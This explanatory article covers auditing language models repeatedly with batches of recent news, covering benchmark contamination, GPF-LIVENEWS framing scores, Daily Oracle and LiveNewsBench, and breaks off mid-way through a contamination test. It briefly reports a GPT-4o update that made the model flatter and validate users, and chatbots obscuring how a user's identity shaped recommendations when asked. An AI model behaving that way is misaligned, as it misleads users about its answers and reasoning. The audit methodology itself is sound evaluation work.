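# Auditing Language Models Repeatedly with Batches of Recent News

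## Why auditors use recent news, and why results can move

In a behavioural audit, the auditor sends prompts to a language model and scores its answers. This doesn't require access to the model's training data or its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), so anyone who can use a model can audit it this way. The score might be the share of correct answers, the share of refusals, or how much the answers change when the user mentions being a Muslim or a veteran.

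An audit result is an estimate from a limited number of queries, whatever the measure. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a paper on using few queries to check whether models treat groups fairly, limits its guarantees to the chosen measure, the kind of prompts used and a single point in time. Because the guarantees cover only one point in time, there is reason to repeat the test. Providers change their systems after release, sometimes without changing the name, so a result from March may not describe the product in June.

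### How a fixed public test loses value

The simplest way to repeat an audit is to send the same prompts again. Most public tests of language models, known as benchmarks, are fixed lists of prompts, so a changed score cannot come from changed questions. But a fixed list becomes a problem when it gets into training data.

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems. The question-and-answer sets that developers use for later stages of training often contain similar items. Some developers also add test items on purpose. Deleting exact copies is only a partial fix, because paraphrased problems remain.

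There is now direct evidence of this. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the whole industry had used. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let several raw models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its prompt. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, with the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and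 it dropped from first to last of the four models tested.

A developer can also tune to a test without training on its items, for instance by generating similar examples or by fitting the answer format. Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 89 familiar coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. It succeeded on 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions. All of this can happen without bad faith. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, that when a whole field works to improve on one popular test, the resulting methods will suit that test in particular.

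How much harm a leaked test does depends on how the scores are used. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original test questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. If every model has seen the test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order holds. Those 47 models are from older generations, and ERNIE's fall is a newer case in which the order did not hold. Even stable rankings help little when an auditor compares a model with its own past, because the auditor can't tell from a higher score whether the model improved or the test leaked.

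### News batches and training cutoffs

One remedy is to build the test from material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. A news batch is a set of recent stories used for one round of an audit. The protection it gives depends on the model's training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

Training cutoffs are imprecise. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but that its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from outside, found change points in February 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic's stated date was January 2025, and the model's own answer was April 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the true cutoff can fall a few months after the stated one. It recommends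 using the release date as the firm limit, because weights frozen on release day cannot contain later news. Later news can still reach the model through channels such as a web search tool or an updated system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's message). A recent story is therefore less likely to be familiar to the model, and auditors have had to measure how much less likely.

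One round of a news audit usually runs as follows.

1. The auditor collects stories that appeared within a set window, say the past 24 hours, and records the source, headline and time of publication of each.
2. By a rule that stays the same from round to round, the auditor turns each story into prompts. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, an audit of how models present news to different groups, make 294 prompts from a single story.
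3. Every model under test receives the same prompts with the same settings. The auditor notes the exact model name, the date, the system prompt and any answers that failed to arrive.
4. A person, a program or another language model scores the answers.
5. The auditor averages each model's scores and files the result under that batch, with the individual scores alongside. The average is the batch mean.

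For the next round the auditor fetches new stories and leaves everything else alone.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that a constantly refreshed test provides no steady baseline for comparisons over time. The objection is fair. An auditor who changes the questions every week can rule out leaked questions as the reason for a rising score, but the score may have risen because that week's news was easier. They would prefer to release tests in an encoded form that a model can answer but cannot learn from.

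### What goes into a batch mean

It helps to split each batch mean into three parts:

*batch mean = the model's behaviour at that time + effect of the news mix + sampling noise*

The first term is the score that day's model would get on a large, typical supply of news. It moves when there is a model change, meaning a change to the system under test, including its weights, system prompt, filters, search tools or serving software. For example, a provider might add an instruction to stay neutral on politics, which makes the model's answers to left-wing and right-wing users more alike.

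Changes of this sort are common and can be brief. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, so an auditor running weekly rounds could have missed the episode. A year later, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make its models less wordy, found that it made their code worse when combined with other prompt changes, and removed it after four days.

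Audit results can change even when a model's weights do not. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises developers that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, but says that updates to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can occasionally alter its behaviour in minor ways. A system prompt can change behaviour much more. On a test of political even-handedness, Anthropic (2026) reported 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 when programs called the model directly with no added instructions, and 95.7% on the claude.ai website, where the model follows Anthropic's system prompt.

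The second term comes from the news mix, meaning the topics and difficulty of the stories in a batch, which can change scores even when the model stays the same. For example, if a week of football news is followed by a week of immigration law, the model's answers to different groups of readers may diverge more because the law affects those groups differently. In the audit by Haque and colleagues, stories on subjects such as sport and weather averaged .039 for variation between groups, while stories on subjects such as labour, immigration and voting averaged .058. A batch containing only the second kind of story would score about 50% higher than a batch containing only the first. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the same problem with an exam. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's paper and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may be better,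 or last year's paper may have been easier.

Sampling noise, the third term, is variation that comes from using a limited number of prompts and from random differences between answers. A model that would answer half of all possible true-or-false questions correctly will often score 45 or 55 on a sample of 100. With *n* questions and a probability *p* of drawing one that the model gets right, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is 5 for 100 questions and *p* = 0.5 (Wang). The model may also answer the same prompt differently on two tries. Using more questions reduces the first kind of noise, and averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the second. Many published tests give readers no way to judge either kind. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

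The effects of the news mix and sampling noise can be hard to tell apart, since both depend on which stories went into the batch. One way to separate them is to imagine a much larger batch from the same week. Sampling noise would shrink, but the effect of the news mix would remain, because a thousand stories from election week would still reflect that week's news.

Adding the three terms is a simplification, because the same heavy news week may change one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all. In that case, no single "effect of the news" can be subtracted from both scores. Separating the terms still helps distinguish the possible explanations.

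### Two series with the same average

In this invented example, an auditor runs four rounds on each of two models and scores how much each model's answers vary between groups of users.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .060 | .060 | .060 | .060 | .060 |
| Model B | .030 | .030 | .090 | .090 | .060 |

A report that gave only the averages would make the two models look the same. The batch means show that Model A's score stayed constant while Model B's tripled halfway through. The batch spread, which is the standard deviation of a model's batch means, also differs, at 0 for Model A and .030 for Model B. But the spread doesn't depend on the order of the batches. A model that scored .030, .090, .030, .090 would have the same spread as Model B with no lasting change, so the auditor has to look at the sequence as well.

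Drift is a lasting movement in audit results over time, whatever its cause. If Model B's later rounds stay near .090, its results show drift, but the series does not yet show that the model itself changed.

Perhaps the provider rewrote the system prompt after the second round, the model's behaviour went from .030 to .090, and the news mix had no effect in any batch. Or perhaps the behaviour stayed at .060 throughout, and the news lowered the results by .030 in two quiet weeks and raised them by .030 in two weeks of arguments over immigration. Both accounts produce the same four batch means. If the batches were small enough for sampling noise to have a standard deviation of .030, then each of Model B's results is one standard deviation from .060, and noise alone may explain the differences.

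Model A's steady score does not rule out a change in its behaviour. The change could have raised its score by .020 in the same week that the news mix lowered it by .020, and the auditor would have seen no difference. To separate changes in behaviour from changes in the news, the auditor has to keep something fixed, such as a set of identical questions in every round or a frozen model that answers every batch.

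### Correctness and framing

The problem that recent news guards against depends on what the auditor scores. Some audits score answers against a key, such as whether the model correctly names the winner of a by-election. Contamination directly undermines these audits because the model may have seen the answers in training. Using a story from after the training cutoff prevents this, but the model then lacks the knowledge to answer, so the auditor must supply the article, turn on web search, or ask for a forecast before the event. These methods test different abilities, and when web search is on, a score may fall because of the search tool rather than the model.

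Other audits score framing or tone, such as which consequences the model stresses, how alarmed it sounds, or whether it takes equal care with requests from conservatives and liberals. These audits have no right answer to memorise, so the greater worry is that developers will tune models to the test. Anthropic's even-handedness test is public and consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. A developer could train a model to handle those topics well, and the score would then be little evidence of how it handles a new dispute.

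Fresh stories only partly help with this, because the wording around the story usually stays the same between rounds. If every prompt begins with "I am" and the name of a group, a developer can tune the model to that pattern whatever the news. A new story can also be about an old subject. When a model is given today's report on immigration, it still has the associations it learned from years of earlier reports. These associations can be mistaken for skill in a correctness audit, but in a framing audit they are a large part of what the auditor wants to measure.

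## GPF-LIVENEWS: how one story becomes 294 prompts

GPF-LIVENEWS, which Haque and colleagues published in May 2026, scores how a model frames the news and does not check whether its account is true. GPF stands for Generalized Prompt Framework, which asks a model the same question on behalf of many social groups. *MonitorLLM*, a 2025 paper, introduced the framework as part of a larger system that also looked for factual errors. That system used fixed rules to build a network of people, places and events from live news, then compared it with the network a language model built from the same news. GPF-LIVENEWS drops the networks and concentrates on the groups. Its pilot covered 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, up from nine in *MonitorLLM*.

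### From a headline to 84 scores

Every prompt combines a story, an identity and a question. The story is a BBC or Reuters headline with a short description, so the model has to supply most of the consequences. The identity is one of 42 labels, which the prompt states as "I am [label]". The labels fall into six dimensions: gender and sexuality, socioeconomic position, geography, race and ethnicity, religion, and political orientation. The question comes from one of seven templates, which cover the story's impact, significance, the community's perspective, worldview and values, bias, policy and action, and emotional response.

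One story reported that the Houston Texans scored 26 points in the last quarter to beat the Jacksonville Jaguars at American football. This story goes through the audit as follows.

1. A program puts the headline and description into the first template with the first identity. The resulting prompt might come from a Hispanic user who asks why the game is significant.
2. The program does the same for the other 41 identities and then for the other six templates, which makes 42 × 7 = 294 prompts.
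3. The model answers all of them.
4. The program sorts the answers into response bundles. A response bundle is the set of answers one model gives to one story and question type when only the stated identity of the user varies. GPF-LIVENEWS makes a separate bundle for each dimension, so the story yields 6 × 7 = 42 bundles with an average of seven answers in each.
5. Each bundle gets one score for content and one for tone, which makes 84 scores.

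A model's overall result is the average of its content scores over all batches, dimensions and question types. Its tone scores are averaged separately.

Even a football result produced different answers for different groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama often replied that the game had little to do with the user's identity, so their answers varied little between groups. DeepSeek's models mentioned the popularity of football in many Hispanic communities, the grit of rural life, and conservative values. One answer to a Hispanic user discussed stereotypes about conservatives, which Haque and colleagues attribute to a mix-up between prompt templates. That mistake raises the content score just as a deliberate change of emphasis would.

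### The content score counts shared words

Haque and colleagues call their content score semantic, but the main version works from the words in the answers and has no access to their meaning. It uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of turning a text into a list of numbers with one number per word. A word gets a higher number if it appears often in one answer and a lower number if it appears in many of them. The formula in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the guide to a widely used programming library, is

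*weight = count of the word in the answer × [ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1]*

where *n* is the number of answers and *d* is the number that contain the word. The program then scales each list so that its squared weights add up to 1.

The cosine of two such lists is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no word in common. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, and the score for a bundle is the average distance over every pair of answers:

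*semantic dispersion = average of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over all pairs i, j in the bundle*

A bundle of seven answers has 21 pairs. A bundle of three has only three pairs, few enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model comments on a jobs report and gives these invented answers:

- to a rural user, "jobs may grow"
- to a suburban user, "employment could expand"
- to an urban user, "jobs may shrink"

"Jobs" and "may" each appear in two of the three answers, so their weight is ln(4/3) + 1 = 1.288. Every other word appears in one answer and has a weight of ln(4/2) + 1 = 1.693. The rural and urban answers share "jobs" and "may", and their cosine is

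(1.288² + 1.288²) / (1.288² + 1.288² + 1.693²) = .536

which puts them .464 apart. The suburban answer shares no word with either of the others, so both of its distances are 1. The semantic dispersion of the bundle is (.464 + 1 + 1) / 3 = .821.

The rural and suburban users got the same forecast in different words, yet their answers are as far apart as the scale allows, while the two answers with opposite forecasts are the closest pair. Word order makes no difference either. In the scikit-learn guide, a statement and a question built from the same words produce identical lists. Real answers are much longer than three words and reuse the story's vocabulary, so their scores are far lower, averaging .050 in the pilot.

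Haque and colleagues checked how much the choice of TF-IDF matters by scoring the same 3,718 bundles with a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Questions about policy and action produced the most variation under both methods. The two sets of scores correlated at .82, so they share about two-thirds of their variance (.82² = .67). That is close enough for comparing averages over hundreds of bundles, but an auditor who picked out the highest-scoring bundles would get a partly different list from each method.

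### The tone score

For tone, the audit uses VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the scores of the words it finds, adjusts them by a set of rules, and rescales the total to lie between −1 (most negative) and +1 (most positive). Sentiment disparity is the spread of these totals within a bundle. Haque and colleagues summarise it in two ways:

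*range = highest score − lowest score*

*mean absolute deviation = average distance of the scores from their mean*

If three answers score .60, .30 and .00, the range is .60. Their mean is .30, so the mean absolute deviation is (.30 + 0 + .30) / 3 = .20.

This total is meant to describe a single sentence, and the demonstration in VADER's *Python Code Example* splits longer texts into sentences before scoring them. If an auditor scores a long answer in one piece, the total covers many more words, so a small surplus of positive or negative ones can push it towards one end of the scale. Two answers that differ by a few words can then get very different scores.

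### What the controls rule out

Answers in a bundle can differ for reasons unrelated to how a model treats social groups. Haque and colleagues ran four controls to measure the size of those other differences.

| Condition | Bundles | Semantic dispersion | Sentiment disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real identities | 3,718 | .050 | .513 |
| Real identities, reworded templates | 1,854 | .048 | .511 |
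| Random labels such as "Group A" | 1,288 | .023 | .501 |
| No identity | 644 | .018 | .496 |
| Same prompt repeated | 504 | .014 | .492 |

Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. Some chance variation is unavoidable, since Anthropic's interface for programs, for one, has no setting that fixes the random numbers behind an answer. The noise-corrected score takes this variation away:

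*noise-corrected score = dispersion across identities − dispersion across repeated answers*

On average that is .050 − .014 = .036, so chance accounts for a little over a quarter of the semantic dispersion. Subtraction suits this measure because, for lists scaled as described above, 1 minus the cosine equals half the squared distance between them, and squared distances from independent causes add.

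Repeated answers to an identical prompt had a sentiment disparity of .492, which is 96% of the .513 that the audit found across real identities. Subtracting one figure from the other is misleading, because ranges and mean deviations from separate causes do not add up. If the scores follow a bell curve and the bundles are the same size, the difference means that identity explains about 8% of the variance in tone, compared with 72% for semantic dispersion. Haque and colleagues conclude that models change what they emphasise more than they change their tone. The controls support this, but they also suggest that VADER's scores were too noisy to detect a modest change in tone.

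The prompts without an identity show that the story and the question alone do not produce the differences. The reworded templates gave almost the same result as the originals, so the finding does not depend on one phrasing.

Random labels test whether any label in that position would change the answers as much as a real identity does. The scores, .023 for random labels and .050 for real identities, suggest not, but the comparison may overstate the difference. By default, scikit-learn ignores one-letter words, so "Group A" and "Group B" both become "group", while "Muslim" and "Christian" remain different words. A model that gave everyone the same answer except for repeating the user's description would therefore raise the main score but not the control score. An auditor can prevent this by deleting the identity words from the answers before scoring them.

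A real description that isn't about a social group would be a better comparison than "Group A". *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people in distress, put a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" in front of an otherwise unchanged post, and used "student", "teacher" and no description at all as comparisons. "Student" is something a user might really say, and it gives the model something to respond to. If GPF-LIVENEWS answers varied as much between students and teachers as between Muslims and Christians, the audit would be measuring ordinary personalisation.

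### Which questions and identities mattered most

Questions about policy and action had the highest semantic dispersion, at .072, and ranked first for all three companies. Questions about emotional response and questions about worldview and values had the lowest, both at .040. The other four types were between .045 and .053. A question about action asks who will feel the consequences and what they should do, so the answer can depend more on the user's circumstances than an answer about feelings can.

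Gender and sexuality scored highest of the dimensions, at .070, while religion (.040) and political orientation (.039) scored lowest. The highest combination was geography with policy and action, at about .09. The lowest was religion with worldview and values, at .026, although one might expect religion to matter most for worldview. Haque and colleagues warn against reading the order as a ranking of prejudice. It also depends on the labels they chose for each dimension, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that some labels mix several dimensions. Sentiment disparity ranged only from .502 to .522 across dimensions, as one would expect of a measure that mostly reflects chance.

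### New stories in old templates

Developers could tune a model to GPF-LIVENEWS because the wording around each story is fixed, and Haque and colleagues have made this easier by publishing the identities, templates, finished prompts and code. A developer could attach the templates to thousands of old or invented headlines and train a model to give nearly the same answer to all 42 identities. The model's semantic dispersion could then fall from .050 towards the .014 measured for repeated answers, even if the model still treated users differently whenever they described themselves in other words.

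Developers could not have tuned the pilot models to the published templates, because the researchers queried the models in March 2026, two months before publication. Models in later rounds could be tuned to them. Changing the templates every round would reduce this risk, but then the auditor could not tell whether a new score came from the new wording. As a compromise, the auditor could keep the public templates and add paraphrases that are never published. In the pilot, the score was .050 with the original templates and .048 with the reworded ones. If a later model scored .020 on the public wording and .045 on the private wording, the auditor would have good reason to suspect tuning.

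### A system prompt that asks for differences

The system prompt in GPF-LIVENEWS tells the model to address how events affect demographic groups, which makes differences easier to find. But when a user then says "I am" and names a group, a model that adapts its answer is following instructions, so it may score higher than a model that ignores them. Haque and colleagues accept that the "I am" wording may encourage models to overadapt, and they offer the controls as a way to estimate this effect. The random labels cannot fully do so, because a model told to discuss group effects can describe effects on rural users but has no basis for describing effects on Group A. Part of the gap between .050 and .023 may therefore come from the instructions.

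Running every prompt under a second, plainer system prompt would show how large that part is. *CompAIssionate Other* used two system prompts. One told the model to be a helpful and empathetic assistant, and the other gave it a protocol, written with a clinician, for judging how serious the user's distress was. For GPF-LIVENEWS, a second system prompt would double the number of prompts per story to 588. Without one, the scores describe models under the auditors' instructions and may be a poor guide to what people see in a consumer app.

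### Stereotyping or apt tailoring

A large difference between answers can be a flaw, or it can help the user. Haque and colleagues give the example of a report on US jobs, with made-up scores that are high for geography and socioeconomic position when the question is about policy and action. Such scores would mean the model stresses different consequences for different users, perhaps wages for one and affordability for another. A remark about prices may be exactly what someone on a low income needs, but making it to someone who has mentioned only their ethnicity assumes something about their income. Both remarks raise the score, and the pilot had no human raters to judge which differences were helpful.

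The same difficulty arises with recommendations. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied what chatbots recommended to users from four American racial groups. The recommendations were racially stereotypical whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it, and the effect of identity was statistically significant (*p* < .001). The researchers found it hard to separate bias from personalisation, because the answers reflected both what users wanted and who they were. They want chatbots to disclose when a user's identity has shaped a recommendation. The chatbots' replies obscured this influence when users asked about it, so an auditor can't settle the matter by asking the model. GPF-LIVENEWS tests only identities that users state outright, so it doesn't cover hints.

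Haque and colleagues reply that their scores are "screening signals" for choosing which cases people should review, and that a high score is not proof of harm, nor a low score proof of fairness. If the scores are used only for screening, the lack of human ratings is a limitation of the pilot rather than an error, and the scores could save reviewers a lot of time. A reviewer who read the highest-scoring 5% of the 3,718 bundles would read about 186 bundles, or some 1,300 answers, instead of 26,000.

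But the pilot provides no evidence that the screening test selects the right cases. Nobody knows what share of the high-scoring bundles contain stereotypes, or how many stereotypes are in bundles that score too low for anyone to read. A model that gave every user the same prejudiced answer would have a dispersion of zero, so the screening would miss it. To find out how often the screening fails, reviewers would have to read a random sample of low-scoring bundles along with the high-scoring ones, without knowing which were which.

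## Daily Oracle and LiveNewsBench: how far recent news escapes training data

GPF-LIVENEWS has no answer key, so its scores cannot show whether a model already knew a story from its training data, but tests with right and wrong answers can. If a model does much worse on last month's events than on those of two years ago, recent news is largely new to it. Daily Oracle makes this comparison with forecasts, and LiveNewsBench makes it by switching web search on and off.

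### How Daily Oracle turns articles into forecasts

In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), Dai, Teehan and Ren introduced Daily Oracle, a test that adds new forecasting questions every day. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Every answer comes from a published article, but the questions are worded as if the events haven't happened yet. One question is where the second known human case of bird flu in the US will appear by March 2024. The answer is Texas.

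1. A program picks six articles a day from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. It takes three at random and three from the day's most heavily covered events.
2. A language model summarises each article and names the new event in it. Articles with no new event drop out.
3. A stronger model writes two true/false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions. It then adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
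4. A language model gives each question 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria, such as whether the article supports the answer and whether anyone could have found the answer earlier. Questions with at least 13 of the 14 points stay in the test.

Dai and colleagues analysed 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024, at about 17 a day. Because the program can also work from archived articles, a model with an April 2023 training cutoff gets questions both about events that may be in its training data and about events that it has to predict.

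Dai and colleagues tested eight models released between November 2023 and July 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now more than two years old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current models, but how it changed over time is more informative.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

When the models had no articles to consult, their average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about what guessing would achieve. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues report these declines in relative terms, as 21.55% and 11.33%, which correspond to 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points.

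For the five models with known cutoffs, the next table shows the average relative change in accuracy from a year earlier, in the months before and after each cutoff.

| Model | Training cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −12.41% | −6.26% | −11.78% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
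| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −3.68% | −4.46% | −4.07% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, so the cutoff matters, but less than one might expect. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy dropped from 66.8% in 2022 to 56.4% in 2023, the year of its cutoff, while its true/false accuracy barely moved. Some post-cutoff periods are also short, with only about five months of questions for Gemma.

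Refusals account for part of the decline in some models. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on true/false questions fell from 57.8% to 36.0%, which is worse than guessing. It often declined to predict the future, and Dai and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The downward trend remained when they left refusals out.

### Why a frozen model's score can fall

The weights of these models stayed fixed during the test while the questions moved further from their training data. A model trained on text up to April 2023 can make a fair guess about the news of May 2023, because most of the same people hold the same offices and most of the same disputes continue. By late 2024 there have been elections, new products and new wars, and the model's knowledge is less useful. In terms of the three parts of a batch mean, the drift in scores comes from the effect of the news, which lowers the score a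 little more each month while the model's behaviour stays constant.

Accuracy also fell before the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about the most recent months. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data for a 2023 model would include many more accounts of a 2020 election than of one held a few weeks before the cutoff.

Dai and colleagues tested whether missing facts fully explain the decline by giving models five articles from before each event, chosen by keyword search. Mixtral did better with more recent articles, but its accuracy still fell over time. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse with retrieved articles. They also gave the models the article containing the answer. Most then scored around 90%, but most still did slightly worse on later articles.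 Dai and colleagues conclude that a model's general picture of language and the world goes out of date along with its facts.

Accuracy fell faster after September 2021 in all eight models, although the known training cutoffs range from that month to July 2024. Dai and colleagues suspect that text from before September 2021 is overrepresented in training data. Questions that became harder over time could also explain part of this shared drop. The mix of topics stayed fairly stable, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

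Some support for the ageing explanation comes from a measure that uses no questions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, took BBC articles and calculated how much probability open models gave to each successive piece of the text. They expressed the result in bits per character, where a lower number means that the model predicts the text better:

*bits per character = −(sum of the log probabilities of each piece of text) / (number of characters)*

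The figure rose for BBC news between 2020 and 2023, so the models predicted later articles less well. It fell slightly for scientific papers. The worsening therefore seems to affect news in particular, which fits the idea that new names and events cause it.

### LiveNewsBench: the same questions with and without search

Daily Oracle's questions allow a lot of guessing, since even a model that knows nothing should get half the true/false questions right. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) requires a short factual answer and offers no options. A program writes the questions from recent articles and makes them hard enough to need several searches. One question asks for the sum of the service games the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz lost in winning the 2022 US Open and the sets he played in winning it in 2025.

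Zhang and colleagues ran the models on the 200 questions that people had checked, first with up to five searches and five page visits per question, then with no internet access. All the models below date from 2025.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 20.5% |
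| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0% | 10.0% |

The models scored low without search, when they could rely only on training data and guesswork. The gain from search is harder to interpret because it also depends on how well each model searches. Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similarly low scores without search, but Kimi gained half as much from searching. Kimi wrote its search requests in the wrong format for 44% of questions.

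Gemini 3 Pro, without search, correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older test of current knowledge, and 20.5% of those in LiveNewsBench. Some of that difference must come from the difficulty of the questions, so freshness alone does not explain the low scores. Few models could give the number of service games Alcaraz lost in 2022, however often the tournament appeared in their training data.

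Comparing older and newer events within the same test gives a cleaner estimate. Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, ran 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions on newer models in August 2026 (*You.com vs built-in web search*, 2026). Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 64% of the questions about events in May 2025 and 34% of those from December. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 29% to 12%. With search, monthly scores stayed between 74% and 94%.

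For GPT-5.6 Terra, that is a difference of 30 points between events seven months apart. With 108 questions for May and 243 for December, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. After adjusting for news category and question type, Braintrust still found that accuracy without search rose by 5.7 points for every three months of age, averaged over four models. The effect of age varied widely between models, at 11.6 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.7 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that answered only 2.8% of all the questions without search.

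Zhang and colleagues designed the question-writing program so that they could update the test often. But even when a test is updated regularly, an auditor may run questions about older news. The newest events in Braintrust's set were already 236 days old, and Braintrust warns that its results may not apply to breaking news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on breaking news, using same-day BBC reports.

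Automatic question writing doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Six models also answered the full, mostly unchecked set. Their scores differed by at most 5.1 points from their scores on the checked questions, and their ranking stayed the same. Individual answers in the key can still be wrong. Every search setup in Braintrust's run found that the Dutch party Forum for Democracy went from three seats to seven in the 2025 election, a gain of four, but the answer key lists a gain of three.

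### How a recent story can already be familiar

News enters training data most directly through a later training update. If a model was trained on data up to January, its autumn replacement may have been trained on stories from March. The auditor may not notice the replacement, because an endpoint (the address programs use to reach a provider's model) can keep its name when the model changes. Repeating a March batch in October could then produce a higher score simply because the new version was trained on March's news.

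Cutoff dates are a weak safeguard against this. Providers' dates can be wrong by several months, as the conflicting estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 showed, and Dai and colleagues had no date for three of their eight models. Even an accurate date marks a gradual decline in what a model knows. In Braintrust's run, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy without search was 53% for events in August 2025, 52% for October, 47% for November and 34% for December, with no clear point at which its knowledge stopped.

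A model with web search can answer questions about news it wasn't trained on. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's score rose from 10.0% to 84.5% when Zhang and colleagues turned search on, so an auditor testing a model's own knowledge has to make sure search is off. Zhang and colleagues have also published their questions and answers, so a model with search could find the answer key.

Earlier coverage is harder to avoid, since most news continues an older story. One Daily Oracle question from May 2024 was how Uber and Lyft would respond if Minnesota's proposed rules on drivers' pay became law. The answer, from an article published the same day, was that they would plan to leave the market. Mixtral answered incorrectly on its own but correctly when given older articles, including one from May 2023 that reported Uber was threatening to cut most of its service in Minnesota over a similar bill.

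Daily Oracle's filter is meant to remove questions that earlier reports had already answered, but people find it hard to judge which questions those are. When four reviewers rated 60 questions for this, their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = .02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same words also recur in the news. In the true/false questions, the number of days a word had appeared in the past 100 almost perfectly predicted how likely it was to appear the next day (*R*² = .98).

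Some outcomes are easy to guess without earlier coverage. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock in 2025. Many models correctly named the CIA without having read about the strike, because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. Dai and colleagues gave their question-writing model a good example to follow, a question about whether children's sketches of violent scenes would be found at Pompeii by May 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless it had happened. The matching question with the answer "no" reduces the problem, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that questions written from news reports favour events that took place.

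A correct answer about a recent event is therefore weak evidence of contamination, because the model may have read that story, read an earlier story, or made a sensible guess.

### Testing for contamination from outside

Contamination tests try to detect training text directly. Most need the probabilities that a model gave to each word, but commercial providers reveal few or none of these. A black-box test uses only the text that the model returns. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Uncovering the Tells*.

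1. The auditor takes a passage from the collection under suspicion and chooses 16 places in it, favouring wording that the passage shares with three similar passages from the same collection.
2. At each place, the auditor gives the model the text up to that point and records the next token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
3. The auditor does this again with excerpts from the three similar passages placed in front.
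4. The auditor counts the places where the excerpts turned a wrong token into the right one, and the places where they did the opposite.

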